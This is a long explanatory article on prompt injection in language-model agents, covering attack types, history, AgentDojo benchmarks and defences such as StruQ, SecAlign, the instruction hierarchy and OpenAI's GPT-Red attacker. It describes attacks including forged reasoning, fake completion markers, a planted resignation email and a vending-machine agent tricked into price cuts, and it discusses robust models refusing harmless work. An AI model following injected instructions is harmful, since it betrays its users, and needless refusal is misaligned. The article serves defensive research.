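# The unsolved problem of keeping untrusted input separate from instructions in language model systems

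## How language model systems come to obey text they were only meant to read

Prompt injection is an attack in which text from an attacker makes a large language model act against the wishes of its user or developer. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. Companies now connect these models to mailboxes, browsers and shared files so that they can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and much of what a model reads during a task comes from strangers. If an email or web page contains an instruction, the model may follow it.

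Security researchers have known about this flaw since 2022, and nobody has fixed it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), told a security conference in June 2026 that it remained an unsolved problem of architecture. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some expect training and screening to make successful attacks rare enough to tolerate, while others want models designed to keep instructions separate from the text they read. Another group would leave the model as it is and enforce the rules in ordinary software around it. Still others advise against ever giving one system the combination of access that makes a successful attack damaging.

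### One sequence of tokens

Software first splits text into tokens, which are short pieces, often a word or part of a word. The model uses the whole series of tokens to compute which one is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The context window is the single sequence of tokens, from all sources, that the model processes before it produces its next output.

In a working assistant, that sequence starts with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request, the model's own earlier replies, and any documents the assistant has fetched. Developers wrap each part in markers that give it a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the request, assistant for the model's output, and tool for outside material. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking of these roles, in which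 system prompts outrank user messages and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions to follow. This ranking is usually called the instruction hierarchy, and companies train their models to follow it.

The markers that separate instructions from untrusted text are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. A model follows them only to the extent that it has been trained to, which makes training the weak point. No separate mechanism stops the words of a fetched document from affecting what the model does next. The document has to have some effect, because otherwise the model could not summarise it.

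This becomes a security problem when the model has tools. A tool is a function the model can request, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. The model writes a request in a fixed format, naming the function and the values to pass to it. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the function and adds the result to the context window. The model then reads the longer sequence and writes either another request or a final answer. A language model that runs in this loop is an agent. The word has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* notes, but most systems called agents use this loop.

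### The meeting notes

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the budget document to the address given in the notes of Tuesday's meeting. The assistant has one tool that reads files and another that sends email. Just before it sends anything, its context window holds, in this order:

1. the developer's instructions, with a description of the two tools (system);
2. the user's request (user);
3. the model's request to open the notes (assistant);
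4. the full text of the notes (tool).

The model should next output a request to email the budget to the colleague whose address is in the notes. But several people can edit the notes, and one of them is an attacker. The notes are therefore untrusted content, meaning text, images or data that someone other than the user or developer could have written or altered.

The attacker might add a passage, worded as though the user had written it, asking the assistant to also send the salary file to an outside address. If the model complies, it performs an action that nobody with authority requested. The attack has then changed the control flow, meaning which actions the agent takes and in what order. It has also caused exfiltration, the transfer of private data to a place the attacker can read.

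A less conspicuous attack targets the data flow. The attacker adds no instruction, but replaces the colleague's address in the notes with a similar one. The agent opens the notes, finds an address and sends the budget there, as the user asked. It takes the right actions in the right order, but passes a wrong value to one of them.

A safeguard against the first attack can be useless against the second. A filter that scans documents for hidden commands could catch the one in the first version of the notes, but the second version contains no command. A reference monitor, which is ordinary software that checks every requested action against a policy before the action runs, has a similar limit. It could block the second email because the task calls for only one, but to catch the altered address it would need a record of where the address came from. Information-flow control keeps such a record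 by labeling data by source or secrecy, and uses the labels to decide what each piece may influence or where it may go. Even then, a label can show only that the address came from an editable file, which is where the user told the assistant to look.

Some cases fall in between. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one of the listings contains an instruction to always choose that hotel. An agent that obeys the instruction takes no extra action, but its answer to the user is corrupted.

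### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Both attacks on the notes are indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives in content that the system reads while working, and the user is the victim. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text, usually to override the developer's instructions. For example, a user might make a translation service write jokes or print the hidden instructions that its owner's business depends on.

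In jailbreaking, the user is also the adversary, but is trying to get past safety rules that the model's maker trained into it, for instance to obtain a recipe for a weapon. Willison (2024), a software developer, objected to using one term for both because prompt injection is an attack on the application, and its severity depends on what that application can do. In his essay series *Prompt injection*, he also gives a practical reason to distinguish them. A detector trained on jailbreaks will probably flag a plea for napalm recipes, but it may well pass an email that asks an assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a stranger, because nothing in that request is offensive. The request is an attack only because of where it came from, since the assistant's owner might give the same order on any working day.

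Sources differ, however, on what "prompt injection" covers. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. A product advertised as protection against "prompt injection" may therefore have been designed for any of these attacks. The methods also overlap, since tricks that defeat a model's safety training can also defeat its training to ignore instructions in documents.

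### From a private report to a named attack

The security company Preamble found the weakness in GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. It published the correspondence on 22 September, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The weakness was already public by then, because Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter earlier that month. In these examples, GPT-3 received an instruction to translate a sentence into French, but it followed an instruction inside the sentence to disregard the first one and write something else. Goodside then expanded the developer's instruction to warn that the text might contain such a trick, but the trick still worked.

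Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gave the attack its lasting name on 12 September, although a Twitter user had used the phrase in May. The name is an analogy with SQL injection, an old database attack with a well-known fix. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

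In these early examples the person typing was the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues described attacks by a third party, which they called indirect prompt injection. Once a model retrieves documents for its user, they argued, an attacker needs no access to the system and only has to place text where the system is likely to fetch it. The text could be, for example, in a public web page pushed up the search rankings, an email to the victim's assistant, or a comment in shared code. A short first injection could also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They tested these attacks on made-up applications and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Text on the page affected the chatbot even when the user couldn't see it. They also observed that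 an attacker often didn't need to script each step, because the model would work out the details from a stated goal.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its programmer has carelessly built the command by joining the opening of the command, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark into a single string. The database parses this string, using the grammar of SQL to work out which parts are commands and which are values. If a visitor types a quotation mark in the middle of the name, the value ends early and the database reads the rest of the "name" as a further command, which could delete a table.

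In a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database parses the command, which fixes its structure. The program then sends the name separately, and the database treats it as a value, whatever characters it contains.

The same steps fail with the meeting notes. A developer can write the instructions first and supply the notes later, but both end up in the context window, and the model doesn't parse and fix its task before it reads the notes. It works out what to do from the whole sequence each time it generates a token, and it has no grammar that marks a span of text as inert. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have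 a complete remedy of the kind that SQL injection has.

People tried to imitate database defenses within days of prompt injection being named. Willison wished for a version of GPT-3 that would take the instruction and the data as separate inputs. A reader replied that OpenAI already offered such a model, and that hostile text in the data field could still take it over. Goodside suggested enclosing the untrusted text in quotation marks, as in program code, but another programmer soon found an input that appeared to get around them. Quotation marks protect a database because its parser always follows a rule about them. A language model treats them only as evidence of how the text is likely to continue, which other text can outweigh.

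Computer hardware had a similar problem. Memory holds programs and data as the same kind of bytes, and attackers learned to make the processor run their data as code by sending a program more input than it had room for, which overwrote other parts of memory. Processors now have a no-execute bit, which marks a region of memory whose contents the processor will not run. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several American universities and elsewhere, cites this bit and the parameterised query as precedents for separating instructions from data, and observes that language models have no equivalent. A role marker also labels a region, but it is only one of many influences on the model's next token, whereas the processor strictly enforces the no-execute bit.

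The comparison with databases is limited because a parameterised query prevents a value from changing the command but does not check whether the value is correct. If an attacker has altered the address stored in a customer's record, a safe query will return the wrong address. The altered address in the meeting notes causes the same problem, so a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still send the budget to the attacker. It is also unclear where the boundary should be, because the user wants the notes to determine part of what the assistant does.

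### How researchers measure attacks

Nearly every test measures attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal, or the share of scenarios in which they achieve it within a stated number of attempts. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that a system still completes with a defence in place. Neither number means much alone, because an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate tasks.

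The usual test bed for agents is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four working environments with dummy data and real tool calls, and pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
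| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The hostile text sits where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment to see whether, for example, money was transferred or a message was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over using a second language model as a judge, since an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. They report utility with and without attacks, and the attack success rate.

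In their first results, attack success rates varied widely around the average. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases but never achieved one of the attacker goals in the travel environment. Wording also mattered a great deal. A message with no names in it worked 45.8% of the time, but the same message worked only 23.7% of the time when it addressed GPT-4o by the name of a rival model. More capable models also tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as they did at the user's, so a low attack success rate can be a sign of incompetence.

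The number of attempts matters as much as the wording. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 1% per attempt, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance. Independence is a simplification, because a real attacker can learn from failures. Researchers therefore distinguish fixed attacks, which are written in advance, from adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to a particular defence. It is easy to build a defence that stops every attack on a known list and little else. Debenedetti and colleagues made AgentDojo extensible so that others could add adaptive attacks, and they included a mild example in which counting an attack as successful if any of four wordings worked raised the success rate by another 10%.

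AgentDojo remains in wide use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900 pairings, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through its four environments. Some groups now add harder tests. *StepGuard* (2026) reports results on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In AgentDyn, outside documents sometimes contain instructions the agent should follow, so an agent can no longer rely on ignoring every instruction in a tool result to score well.

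AgentDojo's format also fits one of the two harms in the meeting notes better than the other. Each attacker goal is an instruction to the agent with its own sequence of tool calls, which suits the added request for the salary file. The swapped address contains no instruction, so a defence could score perfectly on tests of this form without being tested against that kind of change.

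## The view that training and screening can make attacks rare enough

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell general-purpose agents, and neither promises to eliminate prompt injection. They aim to make successful attacks so rare, and so hard to carry out, that people can reasonably use the agents anyway. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI's post about the agent in its web browser, states this view most clearly. In it, OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and concedes that the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Its goal is an agent that users can trust as they would trust a highly competent, security-aware colleague. Such a colleague might still fall for a clever fraud, but few employers would consider that risk a reason to withhold email access.

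Developers try to make attacks rare enough by training the model to ignore instructions in untrusted content and by screening that content before the model acts on it.

### Reserved markers and ranked instructions

An attacker who can edit the meeting notes can also imitate the markers that separate roles. In a completion attack, the document contains a fake reply to the user's request, followed by a fake new request, so that the original request appears finished. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) found in *StruQ* that this attack worked in 96% of tests on an undefended Llama model when the attacker copied the real markers exactly.

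The defence has two parts. The first is a program that assembles the model's input. It marks the boundary between instruction and data with reserved tokens, and deletes any text in the data that would produce those tokens. The program repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one forged marker can join the text on either side into another. This prevents an attacker from forging the exact markers, though near imitations still get through.

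The second part is training. Chen and colleagues started with a standard set of examples, each with an instruction, a good answer, and often some data to work on. They left half unchanged. In the other half, they inserted an instruction from another example into any data, sometimes after a fake reply and imitation markers. The correct answer stayed the same, so the model learned to follow the instruction in the proper place and ignore the one in the data.

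After this training, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, and the quality of the model's ordinary answers barely changed. Attacks found by automated search succeeded far more often. The strongest, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's internal calculations to find a string of tokens that makes the attacker's preferred output more likely. It still succeeded in 58% of tests on Llama, down from 97%. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the search fitting each attack to the task at hand, whereas the training examples contained only generic insertions.

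Two months later, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) extended the idea from two levels to several in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training the model to defer to the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the developer's purpose. For example, a developer's car sales assistant should comply when a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not when the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar.

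Wallace and colleagues used different training data for compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a Spanish poem of a certain length, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to produce the same answer as for the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. As a simplification, they treated every instruction in a web page as illegitimate. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts so that they become more likely, to train a second model to write injections into search results. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without the injections.

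Wallace and colleagues' training raised robustness by up to 63% on their main tests, and by up to 34% on types of attack deliberately left out of the training. Writing the same ranking into the system prompt helped much less. OpenAI later used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five levels and penalises violations near the top more heavily. Wallace and colleagues still expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

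### Training on the wrong answer as well as the right one

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traced StruQ's weakness to its training objective, which raised the probability of the right answer but did not directly lower the probability of the wrong one. A language model can produce so many different answers that making one more likely has little effect on most of the others, including the one the attacker wants.

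SecAlign shows the model both. Suppose an example asks for a program that tests whether a number is prime, and the researchers add an unrelated question about dinosaurs to its data. The preferred answer is the program, and the rejected answer is the reply about dinosaurs, which they can copy from the example that the question came from. Nobody has to label anything by hand. The training then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

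*L* = −log σ( β log [ π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) ] − β log [ π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) ] )

- *x* is the whole input, including the injected instruction.
- *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer, which responds to the user's instruction, and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected answer, which responds to the injected one.
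- π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* to input *x* under the model in training, whose adjustable weights are θ.
- π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

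Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. At the start the two copies are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log(½), or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the difference between the two logarithms has to reach about 46 before the loss drops to 0.01, so training continues to widen the gap long after the model favours the preferred answer. In an experiment on a small Llama model, StruQ reduced the average log probability of the attacker's answer to about −140, and SecAlign reduced it to about −300.

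This method, direct preference optimisation, was already commonly used to teach models human preferences. Applied to prompt injection, it reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8% on one Llama model and 1% on a Mistral model, compared with 45% and 27% for StruQ. The tests were narrow, since an attack succeeded if the model began its reply with a particular word. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes attacks that independent researchers later designed to break StruQ and SecAlign.

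### A secure model that did almost nothing

SecAlign's first tests measured ordinary question answering. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a much larger Llama model and tested it on agent tasks. Utility on AgentDojo fell from 59.8% to 6.2%, while the attack success rate was zero.

The training data caused this. SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned the shortcut of ignoring whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after several instructions in the developer's message. The model therefore ignored the request and returned an empty reply.

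Chen and colleagues moved about half of the injected instructions to the beginning of the data and replaced the example answers, which an outdated model had written, with answers from the model they were about to train. Both changes were necessary, since either one alone left utility at 15.5%.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo utility | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
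| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Web navigation utility | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success, adaptive GCG | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

The rise in AgentDojo utility above the undefended model is specific to this version of Llama, which often failed to produce a working tool call before the extra training. Results on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, are more typical. Its utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. The bottom row of the table shows why Chen and colleagues say the problem is not solved. GCG still succeeded almost half the time, although it requires access to the model's weights, which someone attacking a company's closed model would not have.

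None of these methods helps with the altered address in the meeting notes, since they train the model only against injected instructions.

### Hardening a browser agent

Training a model on a fixed set of injected instructions teaches it to resist similar attacks. Large developers have therefore begun to train attackers as well. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to search for injections that work against the browser agent in Atlas. The attacker could test a draft in a simulator, receive a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before submitting it. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because the harms it cared about, such as a bank transfer, can take the agent dozens of steps, and whether an attack has succeeded is clear only at the end.

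In one attack the system discovered, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent opened the email while working on the task and sent the resignation instead.

OpenAI responds to such a discovery by training a new version of the agent on the attacks that currently defeat it. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model, and feeds attacks seen in the real world into the same process. Atlas prompts the user to confirm consequential actions such as sending an email, and OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need and give it narrow tasks.

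### GPT-Red

OpenAI's most ambitious attacker so far is GPT-Red, announced in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) trained it by self-play, meaning that the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time. This used about as much computation in total as OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. One round of training, using the meeting notes as an example, works as follows.

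1. The training software selects an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of several defender models. For instance, a user has asked the defender to send the budget to the address in the notes.
2. The software chooses an insertion point and a goal for the attacker. The insertion point could be the text of the notes, and the goal could be to have the salary file sent to an outside address. GPT-Red receives limited background, typically the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point.
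3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it. In some environments it sees everything the defender did and how probable each token was. It then submits a final version, and the software discards the practice runs.
4. Ordinary code and language models check whether the attack is valid. An attack that breaks the expected format of a tool result, for example, may fail this check, and GPT-Red then earns nothing.
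5. The software inserts a valid attack into the notes and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. Both sides receive a reward. GPT-Red earns its reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models so that the behaviour that earned a reward becomes more likely.

The validity check matters because an attacker in a simulation could otherwise make changes that a real one couldn't. GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, and it may not touch the user's own configuration files, which a stranger on the internet couldn't change. The variety of defenders also matters, because in early experiments with a single defender, the attacker settled on one narrow style of attack. With several defenders, it learned to probe each for its particular weaknesses,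 and many attacks that worked on one model failed on others.

Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack, in which hostile text imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The defending model can treat this text as its own earlier conclusion and continue from it. Ye and colleagues found the same attack independently.

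OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a replica of a public competition in which people had tried to inject GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. Some of the difference probably comes from being able to test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5 without special training did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack, and considerably better when it could practise this way. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new types of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Outside the simulations, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a copy, then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item to sell at the same price, and cancel a customer's order.

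OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Results on other tests vary widely.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | below 10% |
| GPT-Red's attempts in the replica competition (indirect) | below 4% |
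| Hardest indirect attacks and settings withheld from training | 11% to almost 50% |

The 0.05% figure is for direct injection, so it does not measure the danger from a stranger's email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted the same gap between direct attacks and those that arrive through tools. The bottom row, by contrast, probably overstates how well an ordinary attacker would do. For some of those tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld all coding tasks from the training. The results still show that resistance transfers only partly to harder attacks and unfamiliar work.

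Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and jailbreaks. Images matter for browser agents, which often work from screenshots. GPT-Red can already produce convincing images, such as a coffee shop receipt with an instruction in the small print.

The figures have continued to improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety update of 7 October, covers the next generation. Bao (鲍) reports its main results in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks in the instruction hierarchy test and 97.13% of indirect injections, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna resisted 99.79% and 95.80%. About one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded against Sol, compared with about one indirect attack in 35. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 and published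 the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

### Screening what the model reads

Training changes how the model responds to hostile text, whereas screening tries to catch or neutralise the text. Once an injection arrives, it stays in the context window and can influence every later step. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on undefended agents performing four-step tasks. Injections succeeded 60.53% of the time when they arrived in the first step and 15.38% of the time when they arrived in the second.

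The usual screen is a classifier, a smaller model trained to distinguish injections from harmless text. It reads each web page or tool result before the agent does. If it flags a passage, the surrounding software can delete the passage, stop the task or warn the agent. A developer can add a classifier to any model without retraining that model. But attackers can learn to evade the classifier, and Wen and colleagues note that it also flags harmless text.

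False alarms are a serious problem because injections are rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 is hostile, and a classifier catches 99% of hostile documents while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 documents, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and one attack. If the software deletes whatever the classifier flags, nearly everything it deletes will be material the user wanted. The developer can make the classifier less sensitive, but then more attacks will get through.

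Spotlighting marks all untrusted text, so developers do not have to decide which documents are hostile. They add delimiters or convert the text to a different encoding, and tell the model to read anything in that form without following instructions in it. For example, software might insert an unusual character between all the words of a web page. This identifies the source of the text throughout the passage, whereas a role marker appears only at its edges. The method still depends on the model following the convention.

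Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes how the company combines several of these measures in its browser agent. During training, Claude encounters injections in simulated web pages and earns a reward for recognising them and refusing to comply. When the agent is in use, classifiers scan all untrusted content entering the context window for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. If they detect any, Claude changes how it proceeds. A team of human experts also attacks the system continuously.

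The layers help most when they fail on different attacks. If 1% of attacks would get past the model and the classifier misses a tenth of those, only one attack in a thousand succeeds. But if an attacker finds wording that defeats both, the classifier adds no protection. Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, with the safeguards in place, and called this a "meaningful risk". The company also wrote that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI's later results with GPT-Red suggest that automated systems do better, at least when someone has already specified the setting and the attacker's goal.

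### Keeping the agent useful

The best argument for this approach is that it leaves the agent free to do everything it could do before. Much of an agent's value lies in tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance. A user may ask it to read a week's email and deal with whatever needs attention, and the right actions will depend on what the messages contain. A trained model can still read all of them, choose its next step based on what it finds, and use any of its tools. A defence that fixes the plan beforehand, or takes away the ability to send email, makes some of these tasks impossible. *Meta-SecAlign* also points out that training adds no delay or cost when the agent runs.

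Its supporters also expect the defence to improve as models do. The attacker in self-play is itself a language model, so a better model makes a better attacker, which supplies harder examples for training the next defender. OpenAI calls this a "flywheel". An experiment by Wallace and colleagues gives the idea some support. Defenders trained against an attacker that learned alongside them improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. OpenAI adds that its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the defender's reasoning, which the company does not disclose. But outsiders can use better models too, so the argument depends on the company finding and fixing weaknesses before outsiders find them.

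Willison, a long-standing critic, concluded that the laboratories' work does appear to make these attacks much harder. He described a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to get an email agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and all of them failed. If those attempts were independent and equally skilful, the chance of success per attempt was probably below about 0.05%. The agent also had written rules against following instructions in email, so the result does not isolate the effect of training. Willison still would not recommend deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

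Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what rate of successful attacks would be low enough, and the answer must depend on what the agent can do. One success in 2,000 attempts may be tolerable for an agent that summarises restaurant reviews, but not for one with access to a company's bank account, because an attacker who wants to empty the account can send 2,000 emails.

### Whether robust models simply refuse more

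Because refusals also lower the attack success rate, critics can ask whether improved scores reflect better judgement or only more caution. Wallace and colleagues found in 2024 that their model followed harmless lower-ranking instructions almost as well as before on most tests, but became more likely to refuse innocent questions about its system prompt and harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The first SecAlign model passed its original utility test, but when researchers later gave it tools, they found a more severe loss of usefulness on agent tasks.

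Developers have since changed the training to discourage this. GPT-Red's defenders are rewarded for completing the user's task as well as for resisting the attack, so a defender that refuses everything gets little reward. Chen and colleagues also tested whether Meta-SecAlign had made their model unable to handle text that merely looks like an instruction. They asked it to rephrase commands without carrying them out. It did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model, which often obeyed the command.

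OpenAI acknowledges the objection for GPT-5.6. It says it tested general capabilities and excessive refusal, and that normal capabilities were unaffected. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying paper gives the refusal figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much more cautious the model became.

An overly cautious model can also see attacks where there are none. In the GPT-6 report, Bao writes that OpenAI's models sometimes mistook obstacles in its safety tests for prompt injections. An agent that made the same mistake at work might dismiss a genuine warning from a tool or a legitimate request from a colleague. AgentDyn can detect this kind of failure because it includes both hostile and legitimate instructions.

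## The view that the boundary must be built into the model's architecture

Some researchers doubt that training can reliably stop a model from misjudging who is speaking, as an agent does when it obeys a stranger's email or dismisses a genuine request from its user. The model can judge where a passage came from only by the role markers around it, which are themselves tokens, and by its wording, which an attacker may have chosen. These researchers want the model to receive the source of every token through a separate channel. The application would fill that channel, since it knows whether it received a piece of text from the user or fetched it from a web page, and nothing written in the text could change the recorded source.

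Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), a post by engineers at the software company, argues that language model systems should separate instructions from data as parameterised queries do. The application should specify which part of the input is data, and the language model should have a structural way to represent the difference. Red Hat also thinks the people who build an agent should decide what counts as data, because they know how much to trust each of its sources and the company that trained the model does not.

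Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist a hostile web page. It could register the page as tool output and treat every command in it as information, whatever the wording. Or it could recognise a command as a kind of attack included in its training. Recognition fails on attacks that look new, and it also makes the model more likely to refuse legitimate requests. A model trained not to upload a file of passwords may refuse even when its user has a good reason to ask. Ye and colleagues think today's defences depend mostly on recognition.

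### How models work out who is speaking

A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of layers. Ye and colleagues used probes to find out which role the model assigns to each token. These probes are small classifiers that estimate the probability of each role from the token's vector.

Ordinary conversations are poor training material for such a probe because text inside user tags nearly always reads like something a user would write. A probe could score well by detecting questions, without learning anything about the tags. Ye and colleagues therefore put each passage from a sample of general web text inside five sets of tags: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical each time, a probe could identify the role only from the changes that the tags made to the vectors.

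They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the average probability of being classed as reasoning was 85% for the model's reasoning and 3% for the user's messages. The reasoning still averaged 83% when they removed every tag, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. The probes were trained to detect only the trace that tags leave in the vectors, so the wording must leave nearly the same trace by itself, and here it outweighed the tag. Tests on four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters gave similar results. Text in the style of a user was classed as user text with a probability of 76% to 88% even inside tool tags.

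This would explain why forged reasoning works so well as an attack. When Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite their forgeries, keeping the argument but removing phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

Those tests involved users asking for harmful material, so they concern jailbreaking. A second experiment tested indirect injection. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to upload a secret file, and hid them in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Some templates only added a statement that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

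The templates may also have differed in how persuasive they were, although the relationship held after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role each template claimed. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to resist most attacks that use forged reasoning, which is harder to reconcile with their theory. The training could have improved the model's ability to tell roles apart, or it could have taught the model only to recognise forged reasoning. A probe might show which explanation is right, but it needs the model's internal vectors, which outsiders cannot obtain.

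### A score for separation

The failure doesn't require an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email assistant, built on a small Microsoft model, whose only task was to summarise a message. The message contained an invitation to a team event and a request for confirmation, and the assistant sent the confirmation.

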